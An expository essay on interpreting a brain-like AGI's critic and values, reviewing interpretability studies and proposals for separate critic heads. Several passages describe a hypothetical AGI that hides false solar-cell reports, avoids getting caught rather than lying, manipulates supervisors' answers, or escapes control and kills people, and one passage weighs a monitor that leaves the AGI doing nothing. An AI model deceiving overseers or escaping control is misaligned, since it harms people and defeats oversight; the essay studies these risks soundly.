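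The formula was a sum passed through a function called tanh, which squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose two advantages each add 1 to the sum. Either one alone gives a score of 0.76, but both together give 0.96, not 1.52. An engineer who didn't know about the squeezing would find an interaction of −0.56 between the advantages, even though they just add together before tanh is applied.

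Squeezing can't explain the disease example, however, because "ending" lowers the score on its own but raises it when "disease" is present. No function that keeps scores in the same order could turn that pattern into a simple sum. Looking for concepts whose effect changes sign is therefore a more reliable test of the additive model than measuring the size of an interaction.

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a PPO agent on CoinRun and divided its critic's score among the units in a middle layer of the network. They increased the layer's activity from zero to its actual level in ten steps and measured how much each unit was affecting the score at each step. They then grouped the units into features and looked at what activated each one. The features included coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

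This explained some odd jumps in the critic's estimate of the agent's chance of success. It once rose from 95% to 98% for a single frame because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin. Another time it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network mistook the agent, crouching in grey-blue against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw.

To check the features, the researchers changed the network so that later layers could no longer use one of them. They then tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed:

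| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The edits were highly specific. Removing the buzzsaw feature made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and barely affected other kinds of collision. But when the researchers made buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent hit them in 32.20% of levels, more often than the edited agent had, so the edited agent was still detecting many of them in some other way. Similarly, if engineers remove one "deception" feature from an AGI and its score for a deceptive plan barely changes, the AGI may have other features for deception.

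The edits are also better evidence about the actor than about the critic. Both used the layer that the researchers changed, but a PPO agent chooses its actions without using its critic. One could test the critic by checking whether the edit raises its score for a scene with a buzzsaw by about as much as the buzzsaw feature had lowered it.

Some contributions had the wrong sign. In one scene, the buzzsaw feature appeared to raise the score at one spot and lower it at the next. Hilton and colleagues suspect this happens because some concepts occur together. If the end of a level should raise the score by 2%, the critic could add 1% for the coin and 1% for a long wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. In the second case, an engineer might conclude that the agent dislikes walls.

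The claim in Byrnes's model that valence is additive is interesting only if the things being added are concepts that people can recognise. This critic also shows that additivity doesn't guarantee this, which is a gap in the model. The critic's last step is a weighted sum of 512 units, so it is exactly additive, as many neural-network critics are. But the researchers found recognisable objects mainly in the middle layer, and the later layers seemed to contain mixtures that were hard to decipher.

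More varied training seems to help with that. When Hilton and colleagues trained agents on only 100 levels, two of the researchers judged about 20% of the features to be interpretable on average, compared with about 84% for 100,000 levels. These judgements were subjective, and the judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. Still, the difference is large, and an AGI that learned from the real world would encounter far more variety than a video game offers.

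Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, allow a more direct approach. Like critics, they output a single number, but they judge a finished answer instead of predicting future reward. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports how ten of them scored every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One small model gave its highest score, about 4.6, to "LOVE". It gave "pathologist" −9.25, almost as low as "killers" at −9.31.

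Pathologists aren't as bad as killers, but the word "pathologists" probably often appears near mentions of disease and death. The reward models also gave low scores to words for groups such as Jewish, Black and gay people, which Christian and colleagues suggest may be a side effect of training against harmful answers. The Rescorla–Wagner rule would produce the same mistake. If a word appears mostly in answers that people rated badly, the rule attributes part of those bad ratings to the word.

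The scores also depended on the question. When the question was about the greatest thing, the models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones, and a negative question reversed this. Rankings also varied quite a lot between models, even those with similar training. An engineer who prompts an AGI with single concepts should therefore try each one in several contexts.

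## How can we tell what a valued concept refers to?

Suppose engineers trace a high value to a single unit of an AGI's world model. The unit has no label, so they still have to work out what the AGI likes.

Byrnes's idea in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* of using videos to find the unit for "human flourishing" has this difficulty. The unit that becomes active when someone in a video says those words might stand for flourishing, for a person saying the words, or for a person saying them in a video, because all three are present at that moment. An AGI that valued flourishing might work on curing diseases, while one that valued people saying the words in videos might just make a lot of videos.

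### Values about things nobody observes directly

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, describes a more general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. Our eyes detect light, and we use our world models to infer trees, cars and happy people from it. The things we infer rather than observe are called latent variables. Wentworth argues that human values are mostly about latent variables, so those values may make no sense outside the model that contains the variables.

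Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts and wouldn't be satisfied with just believing that the ghosts are happy. If there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to what this person wants. The pointers problem is to find out what, if anything, a latent variable in one agent's model corresponds to in the world or in another agent's model, and to say what "corresponds" means. When he wrote the post, Wentworth considered this the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

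He was thinking of an AI that tries to learn what people value. Suppose it shows them pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People will rank a world low if they notice mass graves in a news photo, but they will miss a genocide that doesn't appear in the pictures. The AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news.

With a valence readout, people would be the ones trying to understand another agent's latent variables. The solar-cell AGI might have one concept that covers both true figures and false ones that nobody will ever question. If that concept had a value of +0.8, both "honest report" and "successful lie" would be bad translations of it.

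Sometimes an agent has the same concept as us but applies it wrongly. A reader of Byrnes's plan argued that someone who can't tell a real smile from a forced one can only care about the shape of people's lips. Byrnes replied that people can care about things they can't perceive, such as creatures too far away ever to affect them. He seems to be right, and engineers could test whether a unit tracks happiness or only smiles. If the unit responds to smiling actors, they could tell the AGI that the actors are miserable. The unit should then stop responding if it tracks happiness, but keep responding if it tracks smiles.

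### Checking a unit's meaning

Byrnes suggests studying when the unit is active and what it connects to. Engineers can also alter the unit and see what changes, and they can choose cases where the possible meanings lead to different predictions. For "human flourishing", three cases would go a long way:

| What the AGI sees | Unit for flourishing | Unit for someone saying the phrase | Unit for someone saying it in a video |
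|---|---|---|---|
| A video of someone saying "human flourishing" | Active | Active | Active |
| A visitor saying it in person | Active | Active | Inactive |
| A thriving town where nobody says it | Active | Inactive | Inactive |

The town is the most useful case. Hearing a phrase brings its meaning to mind, so a unit for flourishing should respond to the words as well as to flourishing itself. Only a scene that shows flourishing without the words can distinguish that unit from a unit for the phrase. The AGI also has to understand that videos aren't real, and Byrnes thinks this might require some training in a robot body.

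Even if the unit responds to the town, it might stand for crowds or sunny weather, so the engineers would also need to test it on a crowded, sunny town where people are struggling. These tests can only rule out meanings that someone has thought of.

The board game Hex shows how easy it is to miss another concept that would explain the same behavior. Players try to connect two opposite sides of the board, and beginners learn a pattern called the bridge, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other and the pieces connect. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) tested AlphaZero on boards where it would lose unless it completed a pattern like this. By the end of training, it could do so. But Lovering and colleagues point out that an agent could also pass these tests by interrupting whatever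 chain the opponent was about to complete, so the tests don't establish that AlphaZero has the concept of a bridge.

An agent's errors can suggest meanings that nobody had considered. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* trained simple formulas, called probes, to predict human chess concepts from the network's internal activity. One probe predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position and accounted for more than 75% of the variation. Among its most extreme errors, all 12 that were far too favourable to White came from positions where Black's queen could be captured. The probe had picked up something close to Stockfish's score but not identical to it. Stockfish's formula can ignore an imminent capture because its search handles captures separately, whereas AlphaZero's network apparently takes the capture into account.

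The researchers warn that probing can't distinguish a concept from something that reliably accompanies it. The network also may not use the information a probe finds, so researchers test this by altering its activity, as in the steering experiments on language models. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a sensible standard for such edits in a world model. An edit should produce the intended sequence of events without disturbing unrelated information, and random or wrongly aimed edits shouldn't do the same.

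An experiment in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) falls short of this standard. It studied a world model of Breakout, a video game with a bat and ball. Pushing the model's activity along the direction for the ball's position changed its predictions, and stronger pushes changed them more. This is weak evidence that the direction represents the ball's position, because a stronger push in almost any direction would probably do the same. Showing that the predicted ball moved to the right place would be more convincing.

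Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, made a much more specific prediction. Their agent played Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They found patterns of activity that seemed to mean the agent would step onto a square from a certain direction, or would never step onto it again. They added these patterns at the relevant squares to try to make the agent take a long route instead of a short one. It solved the puzzle by the long route in 90–99% of attempts, depending on which layer they edited, compared with 28–34% for random patterns of similar strength. Similar edits to a box's planned route worked 56–81% of the time, compared with 4–32% for random ones.

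A unit's connections provide another clue. A unit for the phrase "human flourishing" should get much of its input from units for sounds and letters, while a unit for flourishing itself should have strong links to health and friendship. Byrnes is encouraged by programs that learn to translate between languages without translated examples. He takes this as a hint that parts of two world models with matching internal structure probably describe the same thing. Even so, he expects the match between an AGI's concepts and ours to be fuzzy, with gaps on both sides.

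### Did the agent want cheese or a corner?

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) applies several of these checks to one agent, which Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner, so the agent could have learned to go to the cheese or to go to the corner.

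To separate these goals, Mini and colleagues used about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point. Always guessing that the agent would go to the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time, while a formula based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the agent's choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, so cheese that looked close seems to have attracted the agent even when the walk was long.

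The researchers then looked inside the network for activity that tracked the cheese's location. About halfway through the network, the activity forms 128 grids, called channels, each a rough map of the maze. In 11 of them, they could see a patch of activity that moved with the cheese.

Next they replaced the activity in those 11 channels with activity from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly through the location of the cheese, though they must also carry some other information.

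Finally, the researchers set one activation out of 32,768 to a high value. The agent often headed for the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. However, they couldn't send it everywhere, and moving the real cheese worked better than any edit. The agent must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

This is strong evidence that the channels track the cheese and that the agent uses them. It doesn't settle whether they stand for cheese, for anything that looks like cheese, or for a place worth going to, because the mazes contained no other objects to compare it with. The study also covered only the agent's moves, so it doesn't show what value a critic would have given the cheese.

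### Whose deception does it dislike?

Engineers could correctly identify a unit as "deception", find that it has a very negative value, and still not know whose deception the AGI dislikes. Byrnes would be pleased to hear that an AGI dislikes being deceptive itself. If it instead disliked people being deceptive, he would want someone to shut it off before it escaped human control and killed everyone. People deceive each other constantly, and a capable AGI that strongly disliked this might decide to stop them.

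Training on labelled footage can't separate the two. Suppose people label every moment in a video where Alice deceives Bob, and the AGI's critic learns to score those moments at −0.8. These three critics fit the labels equally well:

| Thought | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Critic 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice deceives Bob | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| I deceive Bob | −0.8 | 0 | +0.3 |

The AGI never appears in the footage, so none of the labels cover the bottom row. Adding more footage of other people wouldn't help. None of these critics has the preference Byrnes wants either, because they all assign a very low value to what Alice does.

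The first-person problem, as Byrnes calls it, is how to turn examples of other people's behaviour into preferences about the AGI's own behaviour. People do something like this when, for example, they notice that all their friends are wearing green lipstick, and may start wanting to wear it too. But nobody knows how to write an algorithm that does this reliably.

The alternative is to let the AGI act and have people label what it does. Byrnes finds this scary because the actions might be dangerous, and because people can label only the deceptions they notice. An AGI trained this way could end up averse to getting caught but not to lying, like the solar-cell AGI.

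Despite these difficulties, he thinks early AGIs should have first-person preferences. An AGI that minds causing harm much more than it minds harm in general would tend to do nothing when in doubt.

Reading such a preference should be easier than creating one. Engineers could prompt the AGI to imagine the same lie told by itself and by Alice, then compare the scores. But they would need to know how the AGI represents itself, which may not be obvious. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a network trained to predict moves in Othello, a board game with black and white discs. The network tends to represent a disc as "mine" or "theirs" instead of as black or white. But it predicts moves for both players, so "mine" means a disc that belongs to whoever moves next. Similarly, an AGI might have a concept like "the person making this plan", which refers to itself when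 it is planning and to Alice when it imagines what Alice is planning. Engineers could easily mistake this for the AGI's concept of itself.

### Do different minds form the same concepts?

Wentworth is fairly hopeful that different minds often form the same concepts. Looking at one tree reveals a lot about other trees, so even an alien would have good reason to form the concept of a tree. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they hadn't already picked out most of the likely meanings. Researchers have also successfully merged separate neural networks, which suggests that the networks represent things in similar ways.

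Wentworth and Lorell then prove when one agent's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's. Suppose a person and an AGI make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. The person's variable L is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** for someone who knows L, X₁ provides no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L).
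- **Redundancy:** either observation is enough to work out L, so L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Temperature is a good example. In a tank of gas that has settled down, a sample from either end is enough to work out the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the positions and speeds of the molecules at one end don't help to predict those at the other.

If L is natural, it is a function of any variable M that the AGI uses to explain the link between the observations. M must contain everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, which includes L because either of them reveals it. No weaker condition guarantees that L is a function of every such M, because the AGI could use X₁ or X₂ itself as M, so each of them must reveal L. The result also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

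This elegant result guarantees less than engineers need. It shows that the AGI's latent variables contain the information in L, but not which units carry it or whether the critic values them. It also can't identify the unit from the video. "Someone is saying 'human flourishing'" is itself a fairly natural concept, since either the soundtrack or the speaker's lips can reveal it. Flourishing may be less natural, because one street in a town can do well while the next does badly. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay by someone studying Wentworth's work, criticizes the literature for having big gaps and too few worked examples.

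Byrnes doubts that this approach will let us prove much about an AGI's motives. He objected that honesty, solar-cell efficiency and daytime are hard to describe as objects in three-dimensional space. Wentworth replied that natural concepts don't have to be objects. Light meters all over a town give high readings at the same time, so any one of them can show that it is daytime. This is a good answer for daytime, but it is harder to see which measurements would reveal honesty in the same way.

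Byrnes also worries about concepts for things that don't exist yet. An AGI may imagine new technologies and then build them, so people would need to recognise what they care about in any future it might create. Wentworth compares this to someone from a desert tribe who has never heard of snow but could understand it once they saw it.

A chess study offers some support for Wentworth. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that seemed to be missing from human games. They kept the ones that another AI could learn, and made them into puzzles for four top grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four got better at finding its moves. However, top grandmasters are unusually well placed to learn new chess concepts, and finding the right move doesn't prove that a player has the same concept as AlphaZero.

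Understanding a new thing also doesn't settle whether to value it. Byrnes gives the example of an em, a hypothetical computer copy of a human mind. Someone could understand exactly what ems are and still have to decide whether to care about their welfare. If an AGI values "people", its engineers can't assume that it will also value ems.

### When a concept comes apart

"Human flourishing" is a bundle of features that usually occur together. Suppose two AGIs each have a unit for it that computes a weighted sum of how happy, healthy and free people are, each on a scale from 0 to 1. AGI A's weights are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and AGI B's are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

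| Situation | Happy | Healthy | Free | A's unit | B's unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling town | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Thriving town | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Thriving town with better hospitals | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Everyone on a drug that keeps them healthy and blissful but unable to choose | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

In familiar towns, the two units behave almost identically. If both AGIs value their unit highly, both will build hospitals. But A, unlike B, would rather drug everyone. We can't detect this difference by reading the unit's value, because the value is the same in both AGIs.

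Byrnes expects something like this to happen when an AGI considers plans that would change the world a lot. No possible future will perfectly match the AGI's current concept of flourishing, and the best match might be terrible. The AGI might prevent society from ever changing, or replace people with an endless game of The Sims. It might also do something wonderful, and he doesn't know how to tell in advance which kind of outcome to expect.

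The maze agent shows that an agent can learn to pursue both features. When the cheese was no longer in the corner, the agent still pursued both, and its choice between them depended partly on how close the cheese looked. An AGI's idea of flourishing could also depend on details that nobody would consider relevant.

Engineers could look for these splits by prompting the AGI to imagine people who are happy but not free, or free but not happy. Byrnes is also cautiously optimistic about building a monitor that detects when a concept is breaking down. One sign might be a prediction error that keeps switching between positive and negative as the AGI considers different aspects of the same plan. Another might be that the world model settles into a state to which it assigns a very low probability.

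He is much less sure what should happen next. The monitor could make the valence of any doubtful plan negative, so that the AGI drops it. This would be fairly safe, but the AGI might do nothing. Its developers would then be tempted to make it less cautious until it was useful, and by then it might not be cautious enough.

It would be better if the AGI wanted to ask people whenever it was unsure. But "asking people" is also a learned concept, and its usual features don't always occur together, for example when the supervisor is drunk or when the AGI has worded its question to get the answer it wants.

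## Can separate critic heads make an agent's motives readable by design?

Engineers could avoid some of the work of decoding an AGI's concepts by adding critic heads, which are outputs whose meaning they choose in advance. Each head would take the current thought as input, as the main critic does, but learn to predict one particular signal. In Byrnes's theory, the brain already has heads like this, the Thought Assessors that predict salivation, goosebumps and so on.

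### Fixed questions about any thought

One Thought Assessor predicts whether the current thought will lead to tasting something sweet. Its output helps the body prepare by producing saliva and helps the steering circuits determine whether to keep the thought. Those circuits can't represent a birthday party, but if someone is planning one and the sweetness prediction rises, the circuits receive a signal they can use.

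Engineers watching an AGI would be in a similar position. They might not be able to decode its thought, but they could still tell that the thought probably leads to something sweet. Byrnes calls this "ersatz interpretability", meaning an inferior imitation. Real interpretability, in his view, would let people look at any part of a learned system and understand what it does and why. He considers the heads better than nothing, though they cover only the questions that somebody chose in advance.

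A head's meaning comes from the signal that trained it, whatever engineers name the head. If they trained the solar-cell AGI's "honesty" head on penalties for lies that the supervisor caught, the head could give an inflated report a perfect score whenever nobody was going to check it.

### Splitting a plan's value by drive

Heads are on firmer ground when they predict the rewards themselves, because the engineers wrote the rules that produce those. Byrnes suggests one head for each innate drive. Suppose the total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards from several drives:

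r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … = Σwᵢrᵢ

Let Vᵢ be the expected discounted total of rᵢ alone, if the agent follows its usual policy. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

V(s) = E[Σwᵢrᵢ + γΣwᵢrᵢ′ + …] = Σwᵢ E[rᵢ + γrᵢ′ + …] = ΣwᵢVᵢ(s)

where rᵢ′ is the reward from drive i one step later. The rewards can depend on the situation in any complicated way, as long as the agent adds them together at the end.

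Suppose an AGI brainstorms, which leads to a mathematical proof, which leads to a working program. The proof earns a curiosity reward of 1, the program earns a helping reward of 1, and helping has a weight of 2. With γ = 0.9, and counting the reward in each situation as part of its value, the heads should learn these values:

| Situation | Curiosity head | Helping head | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
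| Brainstorming | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 + 2 × 0.81 = 2.52 |
| Proof | 1 | 0.9 | 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8 |
| Program | 0 | 1 | 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 |

Brainstorming brings no reward of its own, but about 64% of its value comes from helping and 36% from curiosity. If the AGI had to take ten more steps before it could start brainstorming, discounting would shrink both parts by the same factor, so the split at the first step would still be 64 to 36. Engineers could read that split without knowing what the first step was.

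### When the heads don't add up

The proof requires every head to evaluate the same policy. Suppose an agent reaches a fork with food on the left and water on the right, each worth 1, and it can only have one of them. Ignoring discounting, the heads could give three different sets of values:

| What the heads assume | Food head | Water head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each drive gets its own best route | 1 | 1 | 2 |
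| The agent goes left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent picks a side at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the top row, the food head's estimate is correct only if the agent goes left, and the water head's only if it goes right. The agent can't do both, so the true value is 1. The overestimate can also change what the agent does. Given a choice between walking to the fork and lying down on a bed worth 1.5, it would choose the fork, whose estimated value is 2, and get 1.

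The readout would be wrong too. An engineer would conclude that food and water attract the agent equally, even if it always goes left and never drinks.

This happens when engineers give each head the usual rule for learning the best possible values, which is to assume that the next action will be the best one for that head's own reward. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an earlier counterexample in which learning each part this way produced a policy that wasn't the best. The repair is fairly simple. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) sets out a rule that first finds the action a* with the highest total over all the heads, and then trains every head on that same action:

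target for head i = rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a*)

Another difficulty is that the proof assumes each head adds up future rewards, while Byrnes thinks the brain's critic is closer to a forecast of the next override from the steering circuits. Suppose a plan will trigger a curiosity override of 1 and later a helping override of 2. A single critic would predict 1, because curiosity comes first. Separate heads would predict 1 and 2, which add up to 3, not 1.

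Engineers could avoid this by calculating the AGI's valence from the heads alone. If they trained a separate critic for the total instead, they should at least compare its output with the sum of the heads. If the total were 2.52 but the heads added up to only 2.1, either a head would be inaccurate or some source of reward would have no head.

### Robots and video games

Agents with many heads have existed for years. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) describes a robot with many small learners, called demons. Each demon learned one value function, with its own reward and assumed policy. The researchers ran thousands of demons in real time on laptops.

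One demon predicted how long until the robot hit an obstacle. Its reward was 1 for every time step until the front sensor passed a threshold, with no discounting, so its value was the number of steps left. A step lasted about 30 milliseconds, so a value of 20 meant about 0.6 seconds. Another demon predicted how long the robot would take to stop spinning, and its predictions adjusted when the researchers moved the robot from carpet to a stand that held it off the ground, and then to a wooden floor.

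These readings are clear, but the obstacle demon's value was a prediction of what would happen if the robot kept driving forward, so it could be 0.6 seconds even when the robot was about to turn. Predicting what the robot would actually do required a head for the policy it was following.

*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) used separate heads to make learning faster. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, every pellet, fruit and ghost had its own head, and the agent chose the action with the best combined score. From random starting positions, the agent averaged 23,770 points, compared with 15,375 for a human player and 2,251 for the best earlier program.

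The agent combined nearly 1,800 learned predictions, all of which assumed that Ms. Pac-Man would move at random. The same assumption also worked best in a simpler game about collecting fruit. Value estimates from heads that share a random policy add up correctly, but their sum is the value of moving at random. A high score for a pellet therefore meant that a randomly moving player would probably reach it soon. This was good enough for choosing moves, but people could learn little from it about where the agent was heading.

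An early version also had trouble finishing levels. When few pellets were left, the scores for avoiding ghosts outweighed the scores for eating, and the agent became more timid as it learned. The researchers found this by studying how it played, and fixed it by rescaling the combined score for eating to between 0 and 1 and reducing the ghost penalty. A chart of the heads' scores should have made this kind of problem easy to spot.

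### Using heads to explain choices

Zoe Juozapaitis and colleagues suggested in 2019 using separate heads to explain an agent's decisions, according to *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022). An ordinary critic might score two actions at 2.4 and 2.1, but the scores alone don't show the reason for the difference. Separate heads show how much of the difference comes from each type of reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a reward difference explanation and describes a shorter version called a minimal sufficient explanation.

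Suppose the solar-cell AGI prefers running another simulation to reporting its results today:

| Drive | Simulation's score minus report's score |
|---|---|
| Curiosity | +0.5 |
| Better solar cells | +0.2 |
| Helping the supervisor | −0.3 |
| Saving energy | −0.1 |
| Total | +0.3 |

The shorter version consists of the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages total 0.4, which curiosity outweighs by itself. This would be useful to a supervisor who had assumed that the AGI was working late for the sake of the solar cells.

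Separating the rewards doesn't have to make an agent worse. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports that an agent learned a driving task about equally well with and without separate heads.

It is less clear how much the explanations help ordinary people. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) showed 124 non-experts an agent playing a simple strategy game. Participants saw bars showing the predicted reward of each type, maps of what the network was attending to, both, or neither. Only those who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. A supervisor might therefore need to know what an AGI is attending to as well as which drives are involved.

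Engineers are still building on these methods. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) trains robots with a separate value estimate for each part of the reward, and uses language models to help adjust each part's weight. The estimates train the actor, as in PPO, so they would show what shaped the robot's behaviour but not necessarily what selects its next movement. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) lists separate Q-values for each type of reward as a way to explain agents.

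*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) splits predictions by time instead. For each action, the method predicts the outcome one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. Making these predictions separately for each drive would show that the brainstorming AGI expects a curiosity reward after one step and a helping reward after two. A single discounted number can't distinguish a small reward soon from a large one much later.

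### Changing the weights

Separate heads would also let people change an AGI's priorities quickly. When someone changes an ordinary game-playing agent's reward, its behaviour changes gradually as it learns. But if an AGI's valence is a weighted combination of heads, changing the weights immediately changes how it judges every plan. Byrnes compares this to nausea, which can make even the idea of cake slightly unpleasant. He thinks people will need this immediate control, though he isn't sure how they should use it.

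*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) explains why engineers can calculate the new total without retraining. Each head predicts its own unweighted reward, so they can multiply its output by any weight. But the result is the value of the agent's *old* policy under the new weights.

Suppose the agent at the fork has always gone left, so the food head's value there is 1 and the water head's is 0. Now it becomes very thirsty, and the weights change to 0 for food and 5 for water. The fork's calculated value is 0 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 0. An agent standing at the fork might still choose correctly if it had once tried the right-hand path and remembered the water. But if the agent were further away, its value estimates would give it no reason to walk to the fork, even though the fork led to water worth 5.

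The same limit applies to a theory of how animals adapt to hunger and thirst. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the brain learns a separate value for each kind of reward and weights these values by the body's current needs. The theory can reproduce the sudden attraction to salt in rats that had always avoided it, because the weight on salt changes from negative to positive.

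The paper demonstrates the idea in a small grid with three objects, where an agent learned one value function per object by wandering at random. Changing the weights gave the agent new values for every square at once. The paper calls these the *optimal* values for the new needs, but the derivation only gives the values of the policy the heads learned from, which here was random wandering. Those values may still lead to sensible choices, as such values did in Ms. Pac-Man.

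### Does the brain keep its rewards separate?

If the brain learns a value for each kind of reward, some dopamine neurons should respond more to errors in predicting food and others to errors in predicting drink. To test this, Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings from a monkey that had learned which pictures predicted juice and which predicted banana. Some neurons responded most to the juice pictures, some responded most to the banana pictures, and others seemed to track overall value. This result fits the theory, but it comes from 19 neurons in one animal. Millidge and colleagues call the test preliminary, and they knew of no other published experiment that could test the theory.

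Even if the theory is right, a single neuron may not correspond to a single drive. Millidge and colleagues show that their model can still learn correct values when each dopamine neuron carries a mixture of errors. Anyone reading such a brain would first have to separate those errors. Engineers could avoid this step in an AGI by keeping each head's error on its own channel.

Dopamine neurons also respond to differences that don't affect value. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* describes earlier findings that these neurons in rats and humans respond when a different reward of equal value replaces the expected one. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* found a dopamine signal in mice that reinforces repeating an action whether or not it leads to reward. If engineers copied that signal,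 they shouldn't label its critic head as a motive, because it would mostly show what the AGI was used to doing.

Byrnes bases his case for separate heads partly on everyday experience. People can't salivate or get goosebumps on command the way they can wiggle a thumb, which makes sense if those responses learn from their own signals. He also cites small groups of neurons in the amygdala that become active in different circumstances and connect to different places. He admits that none of this evidence is especially solid.

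Byrnes used to cite another experiment, but dropped it after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw persuaded him that the results had a different explanation. Researchers recorded 303 dopamine neurons in twenty mice as they ran through a virtual maze, counting towers on each side to work out which way to turn for a drink of water. While the mice were running, different neurons responded to different things, such as the mouse's position, the direction it was facing or a tower on one side. When the water arrived, the neurons mostly responded alike.

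That explanation is the feature-specific model. It divides the value by features of the situation instead of by kinds of reward. Suppose the critic is a weighted sum of N features, V = Σwⱼφⱼ, where φⱼ is how strongly feature j is present. Each dopamine neuron then reports one feature's part of the error:

δⱼ = r/N + wⱼ(γφⱼ′ − φⱼ)

The neurons' responses add up to r + γV′ − V, the ordinary temporal-difference error. Before the reward, r is 0 and each neuron responds only to changes in its own feature. When the reward arrives, every neuron receives a share of it, so they all respond.

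The model also predicts that a neuron's response to a tower should depend on how the tower changes the mouse's chance of choosing correctly. In the recordings, neurons that preferred towers on one side did respond more when that side already had more towers, since another tower there made a correct choice more likely. This is fairly good evidence that the neurons signaled errors in predicted value rather than just the presence of towers. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports a visual dopamine signal that also fits the model, though the signal could come from another part of the brain.

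The mice worked only for water, however, so the experiment didn't directly test whether food and water have separate errors. The brain might use both kinds of division. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* notes that different dopamine neurons in mammals respond to threats, novelty or movement, and *Correctness is its own reward* lists several competing theories to explain this variety.

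An AGI's engineers could also divide the value by both features and drives. The features would show what the critic is responding to, and the drives would show what reward it predicts. For example, the engineers might find that a supervisor's presence adds 0.3 to a plan's score through a drive for approval and nothing through a drive to help. But they would still have to work out which feature represents the supervisor.

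### A head for every word in the dictionary

An AGI doesn't need heads for goosebumps. Byrnes suggests three kinds of head that would be more useful:

- **Safety:** whether the plan involves being helpful, deceiving anyone, hurting anyone or changing the AGI's own motivations, for example.
- **Task:** whether the plan will lead to a better solar cell, or whatever else the engineers built the AGI to do.
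- **Interpretability:** whether the thought has something to do with dogs, for example.

Safety and task heads would influence the AGI's choices, while interpretability heads would only produce a record for engineers. Byrnes thinks task heads would be catastrophic on their own. He isn't sure task heads are needed, since an AGI that wanted to be helpful would improve solar cells if its supervisor wanted that.

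For interpretability, he suggests 30,000 heads, one for every word in the dictionary. He expects machine learning experts to think of much better versions, perhaps using language models. Or engineers could use Cyc, a database of hundreds of thousands of human-labelled concepts.

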